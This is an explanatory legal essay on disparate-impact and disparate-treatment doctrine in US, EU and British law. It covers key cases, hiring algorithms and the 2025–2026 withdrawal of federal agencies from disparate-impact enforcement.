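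The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department lawyers who advise the executive branch, attacks this doctrine but also traces its later history. In 1989 the Court rejected a purely statistical claim against an Alaskan salmon cannery, where the cannery workers were mostly non-white and the workers in other jobs were mostly white. The Court required workers to identify the specific practice that caused a disparity and to persuade the court that the employer's justification was inadequate. In 1991 Congress reversed the second requirement and wrote disparate impact into the statute, under which a case now has three steps.

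1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact by race, sex or another protected attribute.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

### Disparities that the law allows

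Title VII does not cover loans, but the same example applies to hiring if a test score replaces income and success in the job replaces repayment. An employer using Rule 1 would hire 75 per cent of the advantaged group and 50 per cent of the other. Under federal guidelines from 1978, a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's counts as evidence of adverse impact. The ratio here is two thirds, so the employer has to justify the test, and it can do so because the test predicts success perfectly. Rule 2 would remove the disparity, but it is not an equally effective alternative because the employer would have to hire Q1, who would fail. Rule 1 is therefore lawful, although it violates demographic parity.

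An employer that set the pass mark at 60 would be in a weaker legal position. It would hire P2, P3 and Q3, which is half of the advantaged group and a quarter of the disadvantaged group. Lowering the mark to 50 would raise the ratio of these hiring rates from one half to two thirds and bring in two more people who would do well. The groups' rates are unequal at both marks, but a mark of 60 excludes those two people for no good reason.

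Equal overall rates do not protect an employer either. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency gave candidates for promotion a written test that 80 per cent of white candidates but only 54 per cent of Black candidates passed. It then promoted enough of the Black candidates who had passed that 23 per cent of all Black candidates were promoted, compared with 14 per cent of white candidates. The Supreme Court still let the Black candidates who had failed the test pursue their claim, because a favourable overall result does not make up for denying someone a promotion on the basis of an unjustified test.

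Title VII also includes a provision that it does not require employers to give any group preferential treatment because of an imbalance in the workforce. That provision and the second and third steps of proof are hard to reconcile with the view that disparate impact is a rule of demographic parity.

### Whether disparate impact tests procedures or results

Legal scholars disagree about the purpose of disparate impact doctrine. In a 2003 article, Richard Primus set out two possibilities. The doctrine might help courts catch employers who hide deliberate discrimination, or it might break down inherited racial hierarchies, whatever employers intend. The first reading treats a disparity as evidence of an unfair procedure, while the second gives courts a reason to care about the distribution of jobs in itself. Green takes something like the second view when he associates disparate impact, in part,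 with substantive equality.

Charlotte Burrows chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) writes that the law's question about any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" That purpose fits neither reading exactly. In 2021 the EEOC won a settlement for women whom a trucking company had refused to hire as drivers because of a test. The EEOC did not have to prove that the company wanted to keep women out. The company had no evidence that the test was related to the job, and many of the women had already done such work successfully.

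This account best fits the steps of proof in a disparate impact case. A disparity in results starts the inquiry, but the outcome depends mostly on the employer's grounds for its decisions. Disparate impact is therefore closer to procedural fairness than its name suggests, if a ground can be unfair either because it is unnecessary or because someone chose it out of prejudice.

It also means the doctrine does little for people whom injustice has made less likely to succeed. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst made this point about machine learning in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016). If a model accurately predicts something an employer may legitimately care about, a court will probably accept it as job-related, even if the prediction is accurate because of past discrimination, so Q1 would lose under this reasoning.

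### Changing one thing at a time

Disparate treatment depends on the words "because of". In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court interpreted them with the but-for test, in which a court changes one thing at a time and sees whether the outcome changes. The case concerned employers who had fired people for being gay or transgender. The Court imagined two employees, a man and a woman, who are both attracted to men and are otherwise alike in every relevant way. An employer who fires the man for this attraction but tolerates it in the woman has discriminated because of sex, since he would have kept his job if he had been a woman.

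A decision can be unlawful even if sex is not its only or main cause. An employer also cannot defend itself by saying it did not know an applicant's protected attribute if it used an input defined by that attribute. The Court imagined an application form with a single box for anyone who is either Black or Catholic. An employer that rejects everyone who ticks the box breaks the law, even if it never finds out which applicants are Black and which are Catholic.

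Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that the Court's example changes both sex and sexual orientation, because the man is gay and the woman is not. If we keep sexual orientation the same, a man attracted to men becomes a woman attracted to women, and an employer hostile to gay people would fire both. The majority replied that nobody can explain what "homosexual" means without using the words man, woman or sex. That is an argument about what sexual orientation consists of, much like Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument about mathematics and gender. The but-for test could not have decided between the two comparisons by itself, because applying it requires first deciding what should stay fixed when sex changes.

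### Effects that reached the applicant earlier

Rule 1 fails a literal reading of the but-for test for the same reason that it fails counterfactual fairness, which is that Q1 would have earned enough for the loan in the other group. American courts don't usually ask what an applicant would have earned in another group. *Bostock* treats the statement that an employer relied on a worker's sex as equivalent to the statement that the employer would have chosen differently if the worker's sex had been different. The equivalent statements about Q1 differ, because the lender relied only on income but would have decided differently if Q1 had been in the other group. In disparate-treatment cases, courts generally resolve this by looking at the decision-maker's reasons, so they compare Q1 with P0, who has the same income.

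In *Feeney*, a 1979 constitutional case, the Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts policy of giving military veterans absolute priority for many state jobs. More than 98 per cent of the state's veterans were men. Helen Feeney, who was not a veteran, repeatedly lost jobs to male veterans with lower scores. A man in her position would have been much more likely to have served. The Court allowed the preference because the state had not adopted it in order to harm women. The Office of Legal Counsel quotes the Court's statement in the case that the Constitution guarantees "equal laws, not equal results".

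The Court drew a similar line in *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), about a company that fired a 62-year-old man shortly before he would have earned a right to his pension. The pension depended on years of service, which older workers tend to have more of, but the Court held that a decision based on years of service is not necessarily based on age. It left open the case of an employer that uses service or pension status as a proxy for age, assuming that such workers are old. Under this approach, using a correlated feature is disparate treatment when the decision-maker uses it as a stand-in for the protected attribute.

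Disparate impact can also cover disadvantage that began before the employer's decision. The diploma requirement in *Griggs* excluded more Black workers partly because the state had sent them to inferior, segregated schools, for which Duke Power was not responsible. The Court still held the company responsible for turning that disadvantage into an unnecessary barrier to jobs. In causal terms, disparate treatment mainly forbids the direct route from the attribute to the decision, while disparate impact also forbids indirect routes unless the employer can justify them. Counterfactual fairness allows no such justification. It also protects each individual, whereas the first step of a disparate-impact case compares groups. The recruiter who hired half of each sex would therefore pass that step, despite reversing the decision for every applicant's twin of the other sex.

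### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

EU law and Britain's Equality Act 2010 make a similar distinction. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Direct discrimination usually can't be justified in this way, though age is an exception, so whether a rule is lawful can depend on whether a court classifies it as direct or indirect discrimination.

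In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people swim free once they reached state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, so she got in free and he paid 75 pence. The House of Lords held by three votes to two that the council had discriminated directly, even though it only wanted to help pensioners. Lord Goff asked whether Mr James would have received the same treatment but for his sex, and under that test the council's motive was irrelevant.

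The judges in *James* let pension status change along with sex. The law set pension age by sex, so at 61 every woman qualified and no man did. Income does not separate the loan applicants by group, since members of both groups earn 40, 50 and 60. *James* therefore does not clearly support comparing Q1 with the twin. A European court would probably treat Rule 1 as possible indirect discrimination and ask the lender to justify using income.

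A neutral-looking rule can still be direct discrimination because of the intention behind it. *CHEZ* (2015) concerned a Bulgarian electricity company that normally installed meters about 1.7 metres up, but put them at six or seven metres in a mainly Roma district, where customers could not easily read them. The company said it did this because of tampering and illegal connections. Anelia Nikolova, a non-Roma shopkeeper there, complained that the practice disadvantaged her too. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that she could rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination, and left the Bulgarian court to decide whether the discrimination was direct or indirect. It was direct if the company had adopted the practice for reasons connected with the ethnic origin of most residents. If not, it could still be indirect, and the company would have to show that it had no less harmful way to prevent tampering.

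The British courts also distinguish the law on indirect discrimination from a demand for equal results. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), older and ethnic-minority civil servants passed a test for promotion less often than their colleagues, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that they had to show that the test put their group at a disadvantage, but not why it did. Lady Hale wrote that this branch of the law applies where people are treated equally, and that its aim is a level playing field, achieved by removing hidden barriers that the employer cannot justify. The ruling may matter for machine learning, because an applicant may be able to show that a model disadvantages a group long before anyone can explain how.

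### Whether an algorithm can discriminate directly

Most writers have treated biased algorithms as cases of indirect discrimination, because the software applies one formula to everybody. But Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023) that European and British law already recognises two forms of direct discrimination that can occur in decisions made by software. In one, the criterion is inherently discriminatory, as pension age was in *James*. In the other, the protected characteristic influences the decision-maker's reasoning, consciously or not, and a model trained on prejudiced decisions may pass that influence on.

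If they are right, an employer could not defend such a model by showing that it predicts well. The argument is strongest when a proxy matches the protected characteristic exactly. Reuters reported in 2018 that an experimental recruitment program at Amazon marked down CVs that contained the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges. Everyone who lost points for attending those colleges was presumably a woman, but most women had not attended them, so the match is exact in only one direction. A model that infers sex from many ordinary details will mistake some men for women and some women for men. If courts require a closer match, fewer models will count as directly discriminatory.

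Proving discrimination through prejudiced reasoning does not require an exact match, but it does require a reason for treating someone badly. When a program has averaged thousands of past decisions, it is hard to say whose reason that is. A court might look to the managers who made those decisions, or to an employer who knows about the pattern and keeps using the program. The employer's case resembles *CHEZ*, where the Court of Justice considered the company's reasons for maintaining its practice as well as for starting it.

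This argument is harder to make under American law, where the question is generally whether someone chose a proxy in order to use the attribute. Some states have gone further. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 forbids employers to use artificial intelligence that has the effect of discriminating, and specifically forbids using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. California's 2025 employment regulations define a proxy as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected one. This is close to the loosest definition Tschantz discusses, though the regulations do not ban every use of a proxy.

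### Using the attribute to correct for it

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 wrote disparate impact liability into Title VII, but it also banned corrections like Rule 2's for job tests, which are the simplest way to remove a disparate impact. Employers may not adjust test scores, or use different pass marks, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

The conflict reached the Supreme Court in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, gave a promotion exam, and white firefighters did better than others. The city feared a disparate-impact suit and threw out the results. Firefighters who had expected promotion sued and won. The Court held that an employer may take a race-based step of this kind only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. New Haven lacked that basis because the exam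 was job-related and the city had no strong evidence that it had refused to adopt an equally good alternative.

*Ricci* still allows employers to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of all races have a fair opportunity. The legal scholar Pauline Kim builds on this passage in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022). She argues that a developer who examines a model's effects by race and revises it before use differs from New Haven, which took away results that particular people had already earned. In her view, removing an unjustified bias from a model does not necessarily favor one race.

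That defence works better for some corrections than for others. Developers can discard a faulty input or collect better data without treating any applicant differently by race. Other methods use race or sex during training but withhold it from the finished model. Zachary Lipton, Alexandra Chouldechova and Julian McAuley (2018) examined such methods in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* In one example, women have had less chance to gain work experience and tend to have longer hair. A model trained to hire equal shares of men and women, without sex as an input, favours applicants with long hair, so it helps long-haired men and harms short-haired women. Its use of hair length makes sense only as an indirect way of using sex, and it sorts people less sensibly than an open adjustment for sex would.

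The Supreme Court has since become more hostile to open adjustments. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), it ruled against the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. It still allowed universities to consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected their life, so long as they treat the applicant as an individual. By analogy, a lender might find it easier to defend considering evidence that Q1's employer had underpaid Q1 than adding 10,000 for everyone in the group. The two approaches give the same result in the loan example because every member is underpaid by the same amount. Real underpayment would vary, so a flat correction would give some people too much and others too little.

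The case concerned universities, but regulators have applied its reasoning to credit. American law allows special-purpose credit programmes, which can serve groups that lenders would otherwise neglect. In 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending, placed new restrictions on these programmes. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) reports that the CFPB cited the Harvard case and worried that for-profit programmes limited by race, colour, national origin or sex might raise constitutional problems. A lender that adopted Rule 2 and called it a special-purpose credit programme would therefore face serious legal risk.

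European law allows slightly more use of protected attributes. British law lets an employer prefer a candidate from an under-represented group over an equally qualified rival, but not follow a general policy of favouring the group. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, allows developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias. Even when the Act permits this processing, a particular correction could still discriminate against someone else.

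### The case for ending disparate-impact liability

The Trump administration argues that disparate impact liability itself produces discrimination. President Trump's Executive Order 14281, from April 2025, aims to eliminate this liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The Office of Legal Counsel made the fullest legal argument for this policy in its June 2026 opinion for the EEOC.

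According to the opinion, nearly every job requirement affects some protected group more than another, so an employer that fears being sued over its numbers will start to hire by race or sex, as New Haven in effect did. The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, and the government may not pressure private employers to do so on its behalf. Another objection in the opinion is the burden on employers. The 1978 guidelines list 34 "essential" items of documentation for just one of the three kinds of study that can justify a test.

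The opinion reads the statute narrowly in order to save it. An employer would need to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose, and courts would presume that aptitude tests, background checks and the like are job-related. The worker would have to prove that the practice itself, not an outside factor, caused the disparity, and would also have to find an alternative that works just as well and costs no more. The employer would then be liable only where the disparity pointed to a significant likelihood of deliberate discrimination. The opinion borrows this approach from *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court interpreted part of the Voting Rights Act similarly.

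Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson reply that the statute does not require racial proportionality and that the opinion offers no evidence that the statute forces employers to discriminate (essay abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact*, 2026). Burrows adds that employers may keep any requirement that is truly job-related if no less discriminatory alternative exists, and that *Callais* concerned the deliberate use of race in drawing electoral districts. She and the government agree that Title VII's disparate-impact rule protects white people and men as well as everyone else, which people often get wrong.

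The government is right that liability can tempt employers to adjust their numbers, as happened in *Ricci*. But the remedy in its opinion, having courts presume that a practice is job-related, is hard to reconcile with the 1991 statute, which requires the employer to "demonstrate" this. It is also hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, in which the Court held the company liable while accepting that it had not meant to discriminate. The government responds that this lack of intent was doubtful, because Duke Power had segregated its jobs and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. That doubt may well be justified, but the Court did not base its decision on it.

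The requirement to rule out outside factors could change more cases than the rest of the opinion. In the hiring version of the loan example, the groups score differently because of something that happened before anyone applied. If that counts as an outside cause, a challenge to even the needlessly high pass mark of 60 might fail at the first step. So might a challenge to the diploma requirement in *Griggs*, because the state's schools had been segregated. The more natural reading is that a practice causes a disparity if another practice would have produced a smaller one, whatever caused the original disadvantage.

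Two parts of the opinion could also conflict for employers. Under one, an employer likely discriminated if it refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. Under the other, even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. An employer that chooses between two equally accurate models by picking the one with the smaller racial gap could be following the first part and violating the second.

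### What federal agencies have stopped enforcing

By December 2026 most of the federal agencies concerned had abandoned disparate impact or were about to. The CFPB acted first that year. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a rule in force since 21 July removes the "effects test", another name for disparate impact, from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Regulation B governs lenders like the one in the loan example.

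Several federal departments have dropped the disparate impact standard from their rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers programmes that receive federal money. The Justice Department did so in December 2025. The Transportation Department followed in June 2026, announcing that its regulations "prohibit only intentional discrimination", according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the Education Department did the same in July. Officials had used the standard in schools mostly against discipline policies that removed Black pupils from class more often. The Education Department said that fear of enforcement had pushed schools into racial balancing, and sixty civil rights and education groups replied that discrimination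 is not always explicit. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a final rule from the Department of Health and Human Services.

The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, abandoned disparate impact cases in August. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports the agency's two reasons: such cases exceed its legal authority, and they in effect make companies base decisions on race. In January, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2026) proposed withdrawing its rules on discriminatory effects and leaving the question to the courts. In August, it also proposed removing disparate impact from its Title VI rules.

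On 30 June, the EEOC rescinded two documents that were nearly 40 years old, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). In October it revoked its guidance on arrest and conviction records, according to Law360's *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance*. It has also proposed a larger change, withdrawing the 1978 guidelines, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that it sent this proposal to the White House for review. The EEOC's published agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, though the agency did not expect the withdrawal to bind other agencies that use the guidelines, according to the National Law Review.

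### What the statutes still forbid

If an agency stops bringing disparate impact cases, that does not by itself make the conduct lawful. How much of the ban remains in force depends on whether it comes from a statute or only from an agency's rules.

| Law | Where the ban on disparate impact comes from | What remains after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII (jobs) | The statute, since 1991 | Workers can still sue |
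| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | The statute, as the Supreme Court read it in 2005 | Workers can still sue |
| Fair Housing Act (homes and mortgages) | The statute, as the Supreme Court read it in 2015 | People can still sue, whatever HUD decides |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (loans) | The CFPB's regulation and, on a disputed reading, the statute | A ban on intentional discrimination; courts may have to settle the rest |
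| Title VI (federally funded programmes) | Agency regulations | A ban on intentional discrimination where an agency has rescinded its rules |

The changes have the greatest effect under Title VI. The Supreme Court held in 2001 that the statute itself bans only intentional discrimination and that individuals cannot sue to enforce the regulations on disparate impact. Only the agencies could enforce them, so a family that objects to the disparate impact of a school's discipline policy loses its federal remedy when the Education Department stops enforcing them.

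Title VII is at the other extreme. The EEOC's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that under Title VII the agency can make binding rules only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. Its guidelines interpreted the law, so withdrawing them does not change the law. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) says that the Justice Department's opinion likewise does not amend the statute or end private and state claims. Kim and Johnson note that such opinions do not bind the courts. Crowell & Moring nevertheless expect employers to cite the opinion's arguments, and the Supreme Court could eventually accept them.

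Lending lies between the two. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact, and in May fair-housing groups sued the CFPB over its new rule. Mortgage lenders must also comply with the Fair Housing Act. Mondaq therefore advises creditors to concentrate on disparate treatment and discrimination by proxy but to continue disparate-impact analysis, since they can still be liable for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws.

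Private suits have become the main way to test hiring software under federal law. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says that more than 100 employers turned him down after he applied through Workday's software. In July 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let his disparate-impact claims proceed, on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent because they had delegated part of their hiring to it. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday denies that its software discriminates. The Justice Department's opinion expressly does not address age discrimination, because courts applying the Constitution review age classifications less strictly than racial ones.

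The opinion has made it harder for employers to decide whether to keep checking their hiring tools for unintended bias, as Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports. An employer that stops checking may miss a disparity for which a worker or a state can still sue. If it checks, finds a racial gap and changes the tool to narrow it, applicants who lose out may sue for disparate treatment, and the Justice Department's reasoning would support them. The safest change is one the employer could defend without mentioning race, such as dropping a requirement that does not help predict job performance.
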